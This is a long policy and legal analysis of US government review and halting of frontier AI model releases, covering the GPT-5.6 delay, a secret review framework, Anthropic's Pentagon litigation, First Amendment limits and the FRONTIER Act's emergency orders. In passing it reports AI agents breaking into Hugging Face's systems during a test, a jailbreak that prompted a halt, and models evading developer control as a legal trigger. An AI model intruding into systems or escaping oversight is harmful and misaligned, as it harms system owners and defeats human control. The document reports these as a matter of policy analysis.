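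OpenAI's own safety framework would probably have allowed a general release. The company said that Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, did not reach the framework's "Cyber Critical" threshold. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI added that benchmarks could not capture every way of using a model, and gave this uncertainty as one reason for a phased release. That explanation is somewhat at odds with Altman's account that he had wanted to open the launch to everyone, and companies under pressure have an incentive to present a concession as their own caution.

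CAISI ran more tests during the preview, and OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source confirmed to Axios that the administration had given the company a "green light", and late that night OpenAI announced that the models would launch publicly on 9 July. They launched 13 days later than Altman had planned. The White House official who rejected the term "green light" said release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". That statement is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's reported wish for approval from across the government.

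On the day of the launch, Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, but did not say what they were. According to Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*, Altman approved of government testing as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick", and expected the next round to go more smoothly. The review may have made GPT-5.6 safer, but without knowing what changed, outsiders cannot weigh that benefit against the effects of a two-week delay, including on people who would have used the model to fix their own software.

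### The unpublished framework

On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework on time but would not say what it contained. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the text with a larger group of companies and told them it would stay private. The order required secrecy for the benchmark but not for the framework, so the administration chose to withhold the framework. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

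Sources who had attended briefings described the framework to Axios. It defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". For the 30-day review, it calls for high-security storage of the model, limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several offices take part in the review, and they encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. This makes the test results more relevant, but it also means that officials raise any objections when a delay costs the company the most.

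The framework excludes open-weight models. This is a strange gap in a scheme meant to catch dangerous capabilities early, because nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. The exclusion has a political explanation, since open models have powerful defenders, including Nvidia, whose staff attended the briefings.

Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) described worries that companies left out of the discussions might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was also unclear whether foreign governments could be trusted partners. This matters to allies such as Britain, whose testers lost access in the June halt.

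De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing frontier models before release is reasonable but objects to the lack of a defined procedure. Roughly 100 organisations had early access to restricted models by August, with no published criteria for joining them. The GPT-5.6 case had also left it unclear when the review period starts, what justifies extending it and what happens when it ends. De Mooy answers the argument for secrecy by citing export law, which has long published technical thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, while agencies kept their assessment methods classified. Developers can know which capabilities trigger a review without seeing the test questions, which Tillipman agrees must stay secret because developers would otherwise train their models to pass them.

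The order does not require anyone to disclose that a model was designated, how long its review lasted or what changed as a result. The same is true of models released since, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A model that launches on its announced date may have gone through the full 30 days of review or none at all. The delay to GPT-5.6 became public largely because staff had heard about it and because the release missed Altman's launch date.

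### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The administration then turned from individual models to the companies that build them. On 29 September, Trump published "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Each company promised to have internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess whether they work, and a board committee to consider the findings.

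Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*), and its text says that turning the steps into law over time may make sense. He also said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). It is hard to see why they would do this well. A company that finds a rival's safeguards inadequate can gain by complaining, but it may also keep quiet to avoid scrutiny of its own.

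On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to oversee the effort. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). By mid-October it had begun work under a 120-day timetable and told companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

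The accord had no dates until the task force met the six companies in early December. On 3 December the White House published what each company had agreed to do, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

- by 31 December 2026, form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls;
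- by 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The commitments set a deadline for hiring an auditor but none for finishing the audit, and they do not require a company to wait for the findings before releasing a model. A company could meet every deadline and launch a new model in January before its auditor had examined anything. Still, auditors with good access could eventually give officials evidence they lacked in June: an assessment of a company's safeguards from someone other than the company or a worried rival.

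### What gives a request its force

OpenAI's reference to the "strongest path to broader availability" suggests that the company thought refusing would make a general release harder. The Fable order was two weeks old and still in force, and Commerce could have sent OpenAI a similar letter without notice. Only an export order could have stopped the launch within hours. This threat cannot fully explain OpenAI's cooperation, however, because the company was already cooperating on GPT-5.6 before Commerce acted against Anthropic.

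Government contracts also put pressure on developers, but more slowly. The leading developers all sell to the federal government and want to sell more. They had seen the Pentagon's contract dispute with Anthropic lead to a supply-chain designation and a government-wide instruction to stop using its products, both of which a court later blocked temporarily. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum telling defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where lawful, with firms that show a pattern of conduct at odds with its AI policies.

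Tillipman describes how purchasing rules could make review compulsory without a licensing law. An agency might first give a bidder a better rating if its model had been through the government's review, and later refuse bids whose models had not. Contractors who build products on a model would then demand that its developer put it through review, even if the developer had no federal contract. The government's security programme for cloud services developed in a similar way. It started as guidance to agencies, became a practical condition for selling to them, and was eventually written into law.

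The analogy is plausible, but it is a forecast. Tillipman wrote before the framework existed and does not identify an agency that had made participation a condition of a contract. Suppliers also push back, and they were partly responsible for the cut from 90 days to 30. Procurement better explains why companies joined the scheme than why OpenAI gave up a particular launch date.

Reputation would matter even to a company with no federal customers. In *Kicking the Tires*, published in early May 2026, Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, and Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, imagine the headline "AI Lab Bypasses Federal Testing; Cyberattacks Proliferate". A developer that skips a test and then has an accident will struggle to blame bad luck. Concern for reputation best explains why OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements in 2024, long before anyone had used export law against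 a model.

Companies may also cooperate because they want what the framework offers. Those that take part early can influence its terms, and their cooperation weakens the case for a compulsory regime. Altman said the order "gets the balance right". His praise is weak evidence that the companies felt free to refuse, but it is a reason not to assume that all their cooperation was coerced.

### Licensing in all but name?

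In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner argues that the United States already has licensing. He concedes that no single step created it, but says that the steps together let the administration decide what standard a model must meet, who may have it early and when the public gets it, and that companies have seen what can happen to one that displeases the administration. Conner worries most about favouritism. Under secret rules, a president could name one party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other, or delay one company's model while clearing a competitor's. These examples are hypothetical, and Conner allows that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. In October, he was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) which models the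 framework covers and who may see it.

In May, before the order, Ball and Frazier defended voluntary testing. They doubted that any existing law let the president compel companies to submit models. They thought the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry towards defence needs, was the best candidate but still a poor fit. They argued that voluntary testing needed no new power. CAISI would examine a model two or three weeks before its general release, using publicly disclosed evaluations. If it found a serious threat, it would tell CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. If a significant incident was imminent, CISA's director could release emergency funds to help local governments, businesses and others repair their systems.

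In this plan, the two-week delay gives defenders a head start, and the developer still decides whether to release. That is a good use of the time, because a town's water company can use advance warning that attacks on its software are about to get easier, whereas an official's private assurance about a model would not help it.

The GPT-5.6 review had some of these features. CAISI did the testing, the delay lasted about as long as Ball and Frazier had proposed, and the trusted partners could use the model for defence. But officials also helped choose the customers, the delay had no fixed end date, and the results were not made public. Commerce had also found a power outside the laws Ball and Frazier considered, which made refusal riskier than they had assumed. By late June Ball was describing an "informal" licensing regime "with no consistent rules or firm boundaries on state power", as Roytburg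 and Nolan reported. This criticism is consistent with his May proposal, which depended on a fixed window and public tests.

Conner's description fits what happened to OpenAI in June and July, but it overstates how the system works as a whole. A licensing authority can punish anyone who releases a model without approval. Executive Order 14409 provides no such penalty, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part. Because OpenAI complied, the GPT-5.6 case also provides little evidence of what would happen to a company that refused. For a cooperative developer, however, the arrangement can be worse than a licence, because a licence applicant can usually find out what to submit and can challenge a refusal, whereas OpenAI could do neither.

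One of De Mooy's proposals would narrow the difference between the two positions. Review would have a maximum length, after which the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power and gave their reasons. Officials could still ask for more time, but they could no longer delay a release indefinitely without an order that someone could challenge in court.

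## Whether a US power to halt releases would survive in court

No American court has decided whether the government may keep an AI model off the market. Legion's lawsuit over Fable 5 raised the question, but no ruling in the case has become public. Any forecast has to draw on older cases about encryption software, film censors, power plants and coal mines, and on Anthropic's separate dispute with the Department of War (the Pentagon). These cases suggest that Congress could create a power to halt dangerous models. Officials who try to halt a model under existing law run a serious risk of losing in court if a developer sues and the halt lasts long enough for a ruling.

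### Which parts of a model are speech

The First Amendment forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". A halt that restricts speech has to meet a much higher standard than a ban on an ordinary product, so a developer's lawyers would probably start by arguing that a model is speech.

The best precedents for challenging a halt come from the 1990s, when US export rules treated strong encryption as a weapon. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein needed a government licence to publish the source code of Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. A district court held in 1996 that the code was speech. A panel of the Ninth Circuit agreed in 1999, because programmers read source code and use it to exchange ideas. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the panel's opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before they did. As a result, *Bernstein* binds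 no other court. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it told judges to consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) applies these cases to a system in which developers would need approval before releasing a model. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run models, because engineers write them in readable languages and discuss them with one another. They doubt that it protects weights, because nobody discusses a model's trillions of numbers one by one, and the numbers are instructions for a machine rather than a person.

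Whether people can read model weights is relevant to whether the First Amendment protects them, but it cannot be the whole test. People cannot read the grooves of a record either, but the government could not ban a record because it disliked the song. A developer could also compare weights to a printing press, which carries no message of its own. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers use, so a burden on the means of speaking can also violate the First Amendment. The government would answer that a model, unlike a printing press, could be used to break into a hospital's computers.

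A model's answers have a stronger claim to protection as speech than its weights, and a court could protect them without deciding that a chatbot has rights. Mark and Scher argue that someone who writes with a model is speaking through a tool, even if the tool distorts the message, and that readers have rights too. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda by post. A customer such as Legion could claim the same right to receive Fable's answers. The argument is weaker when a model acts instead of writing. In *Vartuli* (2000), the Second Circuit considered a trading program whose users were supposed to follow its signals mechanically, and declined to treat it as speech. An agent breaking into a server is even less like speech.

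A user might also claim a right of access to a particular model. But during the June halt, people could still write with Claude Opus 4.8 or a rival's model, and a court could reasonably see the loss of one tool as a side effect of a security measure. An order covering every frontier model would be harder to defend on that ground. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether software or a model's output is speech, and Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to assume a high level of protection.

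### Bans before release

American judges are especially suspicious of prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it is made. In 1971 the Nixon administration tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court refused to block publication, and Justice Potter Stewart wrote that to justify a ban, disclosure would have to cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". In 1979 a federal judge did block *The Progressive* magazine from printing an account of how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar material, so no higher court ruled on the ban.

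Mark and Scher doubt that predictions about AI would meet this standard. Everyone knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, but in September 2025 Mark and Scher could not point to any comparable destruction caused by AI. The government has more evidence now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face's systems. But one intrusion is far from a catastrophe, and officials would still need evidence about the particular model they wanted to stop.

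Courts judge licensing schemes by a different test. Maryland once required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down the procedure and set conditions for any replacement:

- the censor must approve the film or go to court within a short, fixed time;
- the censor has to start the court case and prove that the film is unlawful;
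- the court must decide promptly.

Later cases require clear standards for granting or refusing a licence. Mark and Scher argue that AI licensing could meet all these conditions, because a regulator would put each model through a defined series of tests and not judge its opinions. They add that a scheme may not need the *Freedman* safeguards if it ignores the content of speech, as the Supreme Court held for park permits in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002).

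Whether a safety test is content-neutral depends on what it checks. Testing whether a model can take over a server concerns conduct, while testing whether it will explain how to grow a pathogen concerns text on a particular subject. For the second kind of test, a court would probably apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling purpose and a rule narrowly tailored to it.

Mark and Scher think a licensing law could pass even strict scrutiny, and they rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). In that case, the Supreme Court let the government stop a charity from teaching conflict resolution to two designated terrorist groups, without proof that either was about to attack the United States. But *Holder* concerned help given directly to named groups, and the Court stressed that people could still speak independently in those groups' favour. Halting a general-purpose model would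 also deny it to millions of people who have nothing to do with terrorism, so the government would have the most difficulty proving that the law was narrowly tailored.

Mandatory tests could also change what a model says on unrelated subjects. Mark and Scher cite an experiment in which training models to write insecure code made them malicious in ordinary conversation, and they note that safety training can worsen some political biases. They reply that teaching a model to refuse bioweapon instructions is very different from DeepSeek R1's refusal to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests. This is a convincing defense of narrow tests for dangerous abilities, but not of a rule that required "balanced" answers on politics.

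The *Freedman* deadlines are hard to apply to AI. A censor can watch a film in an afternoon, and the Court cited approvingly a New York procedure that required a hearing within a day and a decision within two days of the hearing. Testing a frontier model takes longer, as the GPT-5.6 review did. Judges would probably accept a few weeks for a technical review if a statute set the limit.

Mark and Scher's reasons for optimism about licensing do not apply to emergency orders, because the scheme they defend has standards that developers can read in advance. An order against one named model is closer to the injunction the Nixon administration sought against the newspapers. Lutnick's June order set no end date and left Anthropic or its customers to go to court, the reverse of what *Freedman* requires. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts export decisions from the usual statute on judicial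 review of agencies, so a challenger has to argue mainly that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their powers.

Even so, the government has won many software cases. Courts have let prosecutors charge an engineer with illegally exporting nuclear-reactor simulation software and have upheld restrictions on code for making untraceable guns. The judges generally cared more about what the software did than about what it expressed. If officials could show that they were targeting a model's ability to break into computers, regardless of the views in its output, a court might apply intermediate scrutiny. That test requires only a substantial link to an important public purpose, and the government would have a good chance of passing it.

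### Why an agency would need a new statute

A halt that respects free speech can still fail in court if Congress never authorised it. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency had relied on the phrase "best system of emission reduction" in the Clean Air Act to push power companies from coal towards gas, wind and solar. The Supreme Court held that an agency needs "clear congressional authorization" to settle a question of such economic and political importance, a rule known as the major questions doctrine.

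Two years later, in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, the Court ended *Chevron* deference, the forty-year-old practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. They may still find an agency's view persuasive, especially if it is thorough and consistent over time. Commerce would have trouble showing consistency because of its earlier opinions on cloud software.

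Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency can license frontier models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology writes voluntary standards and cannot enforce them. The Defense Production Act lets the president prioritize defence orders and punish hoarding, so it helps the government obtain goods but gives it little basis for keeping them off the market. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth threatened to use the act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions on military use, which was closer to the act's purpose than halting a release would be.

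The government could reply that, unlike the environmental regulator's plan, a letter about two models would not reorganise an industry. It could also argue that Congress deliberately gave the executive wide discretion over exports and that judges are reluctant to second-guess national security decisions. These arguments might persuade a court to uphold a narrow order, such as one stopping a transfer of weights abroad. They would do little to support the theory that answering a prompt is an export, because that theory would let Commerce require a licence for every hosted model in the country, and a court would expect Congress to grant so large a power explicitly.

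A new statute would settle the question of authority, but the agency could still be too slow. Under the ordinary procedure that Mark and Scher describe, White House review of a draft rule can take 90 days, public comment takes another 30 to 60, and review of the final rule can take 90 more. These steps would add seven or eight months to the drafting time, and several new models could appear before they were finished. Congress can shorten the process. An agency can also skip public comment for "good cause", as aviation authorities did in 2003 for a rule on revoking the certificates of pilots they considered security risks. The D.C. Circuit accepted this even though the rule came more than a year after the September 11 attacks. Under any of these procedures, the agency would still have to explain, with evidence, why a model failed its tests.

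### Notice, hearings and compensation

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking away liberty or property without due process, which usually means notice and a chance to respond beforehand. Real emergencies are an exception. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that lets inspectors stop a dangerous mine immediately and gives the owner a hearing afterwards. An AI statute could copy that arrangement.

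A developer would first have to show that it had an interest the Constitution protects. A company waiting for its first licence may have no right to one, while a company whose model is already on sale has more to lose. Mark and Scher see little due-process risk in licensing, but they advise lawmakers to specify what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins.

Damage to a company's reputation can also trigger the right to a hearing, if it comes with the loss of a legal benefit. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit applied this rule to Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker that the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". The listing made Hesai ineligible for some government contracts. The court held that officials must notify a company, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply in writing before listing it, unless there is a specific need for urgency.

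Anthropic says it saw no written evidence before the June order. Commerce could plausibly have claimed urgency at first, since anyone with an account might have used the jailbreak, but that justification would have weakened over the following 18 days. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, opposes an "FDA for AI" but argues that such informal control may be worse, because a drug regulator has to give reasons and hear appeals.

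The same amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. If officials seized a model's weights, the developer would have a strong claim to compensation. A ban on selling access is different because the developer keeps the weights and can still use the model internally. Courts would normally weigh the financial loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month freeze on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), it upheld a ban on selling eagle feathers that traders already owned, without requiring the government to compensate them.

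A takings claim over the 18-day halt would almost certainly have failed. A year-long halt would be a closer case, because a leading model may be obsolete by then, while lakeside land keeps its value. But the Supreme Court has warned that owners of commercial goods must expect new regulation to make some of them worthless. Developers who want compensation for mistaken halts would do better to ask Congress for it.

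### When a halt punishes a critic

Officials can also misuse a valid power by punishing a company for its speech. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a regulator may not use its authority over insurers to suppress a gun-rights group's advocacy. Anthropic's litigation with the Department of War is the first major test of these principles for an AI developer.

The department had used Claude under terms that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 it demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, and Hegseth gave the company until 27 February 2026 to drop them as well. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with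 the company. In early March the department formally labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two procurement laws, so the company's challenges went to two courts.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. In its four-page justification, the department had said the risk had "escalated" partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government no longer defended its claim that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. Just after the designation, an official had told the company that a deal was "very close". Lin also held that the department had exceeded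 its authority under the narrower of the two procurement laws and denied Anthropic a fair hearing. The government remained free to buy its AI from another company.

A month later, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinion in detail. Judge Gregory Katsas read the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act as covering anyone who might manipulate a product so that it stops working, even with good intentions. The majority found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because it advocated AI regulation. It excused the lack of advance notice because the department later considered and rejected Anthropic's objections. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at sabotage and deception,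 not at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It objected that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Clearinghouse's case record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

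Much of the argument concerns how far the procurement law reaches. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the panel relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, when Congress's statements pointed to different threats. CCIA, a technology trade association, makes a related complaint in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), saying that the ruling leaves contractors less certain of where they stand. On the other side, Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, contends that Lin gave too little weight to the military's uncertainty when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the military to change suppliers, but a poor one for forbidding a defence contractor to use Claude in work unrelated to the military.

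The courts disagreed partly because their cases differed in scope. The D.C. Circuit reviewed Claude's exclusion from the department's own supply chain, while Lin also considered a government-wide ban and a boycott by contractors. But the two rulings are hard to reconcile on motive. Lin's account is more convincing because the official who justified the designation cited Anthropic's press statements as a reason for distrust.

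Neither ruling concerns a model's release to the public. The D.C. Circuit's decision relies on the government being a customer, so it gives little support to an order stopping sales to everyone else. Lin held that officials get less leeway over speech when they go beyond managing their own contracts, which would help a developer fighting a halt. But the developer would need evidence of the government's motive, and Anthropic had less of that evidence in June, when the order followed a report of a specific flaw.

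An informal government request can violate the First Amendment. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors "advisory" notices about titles it disliked, and police officers followed up with visits. The Supreme Court treated this as unlawful censorship. OpenAI could have made a similar argument about the GPT-5.6 request, which arrived while the Fable order was still in force. But OpenAI complied and its chief executive praised the review scheme, so it would make a poor plaintiff.

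### Drafting a power that could survive

A halting statute would stand a better chance in court if it included the following:

- an explicit grant of power to a named agency to suspend a model's release, including access through the internet;
- triggers based on dangerous abilities, such as attacking computer systems, and a ban on considering a model's or a company's opinions;
- a duty to try narrower measures first, such as blocking one capability or limiting access to vetted users;
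- written reasons and a chance to reply beforehand or, in an emergency, within days of the order;
- a short expiry date, after which the order lapses unless the agency persuades a judge to extend it;
- the same criteria for every developer, with a public record of orders that would help a court to spot favouritism;
- permission to issue urgent technical rules at once and take public comments afterwards.

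Officials would probably resist the expiry date most, because they would have to show a judge sensitive evidence about a model within days or weeks. Courts already review classified evidence when organisations challenge their designation as terrorist groups, so secrecy alone is a weak reason to omit the expiry date. Finding judges, or technical advisers for them, who could assess the evidence that quickly would be harder.

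## The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, step by step

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Section 8 would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Other sections would set a common standard for developers. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It will expire with the current Congress in early January unless lawmakers pass it first.

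Trahan announced a revised version on 19 November, but her office had not released the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The exact deadlines for an emergency order are therefore public only in the July text.

### What would justify an order

The secretary would need to identify a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

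- giving someone help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so the risk has to exist now or soon, but the catastrophe itself could be years away. A judge might insist on the ordinary meaning of "imminent". The drafters could settle the matter by saying how near the harm must be.

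The jailbreak behind the June halt probably would not have met this test. Amazon's researchers had obtained code exploiting one vulnerability, and Commerce would have had to connect that code to $1 billion in damage or 50 casualties. Anthropic's reply that weaker models could do the same would have only partly helped its case. Help with a weapon counts only if that help is not publicly available, which favours Anthropic. But the bill's separate exclusion for public information does not apply when the only other source is another AI model of the same general kind.

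### The provisional order

The procedure starts with a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary must then notify the developer and give it a chance to respond and cure the problem. The bill sets no minimum time for this. If the secretary decides that the danger leaves no time to wait, Commerce can serve the order first, with written reasons for skipping the notice, but must promptly offer the chance to cure afterwards.

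A provisional order takes effect when the developer receives it. It must identify the model and the conduct that creates the risk, give a preliminary basis for the restrictions and set a timeline for compliance. It must also state what would lead the secretary to lift it and describe any fix that would remove the danger. Those last two requirements would have helped Anthropic in June, when members of Congress were still asking what the company had to do to get its models back.

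The secretary could restrict only certain users, uses or means of access, or allow a model to stay available if specified safeguards are in place. Commerce could therefore block the use of a model for hacking and leave its other uses available. The July text permits these narrow orders but doesn't require the secretary to try one before shutting down the whole model.

### The calendar

The developer has ten days from receiving the order to request an expedited hearing. The secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of receiving the request. The provisional order lapses 45 days after service or seven days after the hearing decision, whichever comes first, unless a final order replaces it sooner.

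| Step | Hearing requested on day 10 | Hearing requested on day 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce serves the provisional order | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Deadline for the hearing decision | Day 40 | Day 31 |
| Provisional order lapses if no final order replaces it | Day 45 | Day 38 at the latest |
| First final order lapses, if issued on the decision deadline | Day 130 | Day 121 |

If the developer makes its request on day 10, the 45-day limit applies first, because seven days after the decision deadline would be day 47. A request on day 1 brings the end forward to day 38. A request on day 8 or later doesn't bring it forward, because the order could still last the full 45 days. However, a developer that makes its request quickly must prepare its case while its engineers are still working out what went wrong.

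These dates assume that the secretary decides on time. The seven days run from the actual decision, so if it comes late, a provisional order can last until day 45 even when the developer asked for a hearing on day 1. But the secretary can't issue a final order before making the hearing decision, and can't serve a second provisional order covering much the same activity unless the facts are materially different. The halt would therefore end if the secretary still hadn't decided by day 45.

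### The hearing and the final order

At the hearing, the secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define the phrase, but it sounds like a lower standard than proving that a catastrophe is likely. The developer is entitled to see all the information the secretary relied on, which is much more than the verbal evidence Anthropic says it received in June. Officials may object because the hearing clause has no exception for classified material.

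The secretary who ordered the halt can appoint the hearing officer and is responsible for deciding whether the halt was justified.

To issue a final order, the secretary must make a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, with the facts and main reasons behind it. The provisional order must still be in force. If the developer never asked for a hearing, the secretary can issue the final order as early as day 11.

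If Commerce has published methods for judging such risks, the secretary must apply them to the model and attach the resulting technical assessment. But section 8 does not require Commerce to publish any methods, so a secretary could avoid the assessment by not publishing any. The secretary must also consult a new under secretary for AI security but can overrule that official's advice.

A final order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, as often as necessary, but each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts. The secretary must rescind an order once the developer has met its conditions or the danger has passed. A developer can apply for rescission and is entitled to an answer within 14 days.

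Commerce would have to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to rescind, although it could redact trade secrets and security information. It would not have to publish provisional orders, so the public might never see the grounds for one that lapsed. Four congressional committees would receive a copy of every order within three days and notice within seven days of its end. They would also get a report on the use of the power at least twice a year.

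### When a judge could step in

A developer could not ask a court to review the evidence for a provisional order, or whether the secretary followed the statute, until the secretary issued a final order. If the provisional order lapsed first, those questions might never reach a judge. Commerce could therefore keep a model off the market for up to 45 days without having to defend its evidence in court. The 18-day halt in June would have fitted within that period. Legion could sue in June on the ground that Commerce had exceeded its powers, but under the July text a court would have to refuse to hear a similar claim against a provisional order.

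The bill makes an exception for claims that section 8, or the secretary's structure or authority under the act, violates the Constitution. A developer could use it to challenge the law itself, but it may not cover a complaint that a particular order punished a company for its speech, which is the kind of claim Anthropic won before Judge Lin. The drafters should cover such claims explicitly, because a retaliatory order could do most of its damage in the first 45 days.

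The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. The court can set the order aside if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful. Under this standard, the judge reviews whether the secretary considered the relevant evidence and explained the decision rationally, not whether the judge would have made the same decision. The court must set a schedule within ten days of the filing, but it has no deadline for ruling. The model stays halted in the meantime unless the judge suspends the order, so a 90-day order could expire before the case ends. After the ruling, either side has 30 days to appeal to the D.C. Circuit.

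### What an order covers, and the penalties

An emergency order can stop development and internal use as well as deployment. That would have mattered in the Hugging Face break-in, which began during an internal test. The order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly works with them to violate it. That last group could include a cloud company that keeps running a halted model.

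Unless the secretary decides otherwise, the order also covers versions that someone has fine-tuned, compressed or merged with another model. It extends to any model developed after the order that is trained in substantial part on the halted model's outputs, weights or internal representations. Without this rule, a developer could use the halted model to train a close copy and release that instead. The rule doesn't add to the people the order binds, so the order would seem not to bind a rival that had independently trained on the model's answers or a stranger who had already downloaded its weights.

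Violating an order could cost up to $10 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. For a developer with revenue of $5 billion over three years, that is more than twice its average daily revenue. A much larger company might be able to afford that, but anyone who wilfully breaks an order, or directs someone else to, could also face a fine of up to $1 million and ten years in prison. The attorney general would not have to show irreparable harm to get an injunction enforcing an order, and the developer could not challenge the validity of a final order in that proceeding.

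### The only federal route

Section 8 would be the only way any federal official, including the president, could suspend, restrict or put conditions on a developer's model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. No other law would authorise such action unless it expressly referred to section 8. An order issued on that ground under any other authority would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to block it without waiting for a final order.

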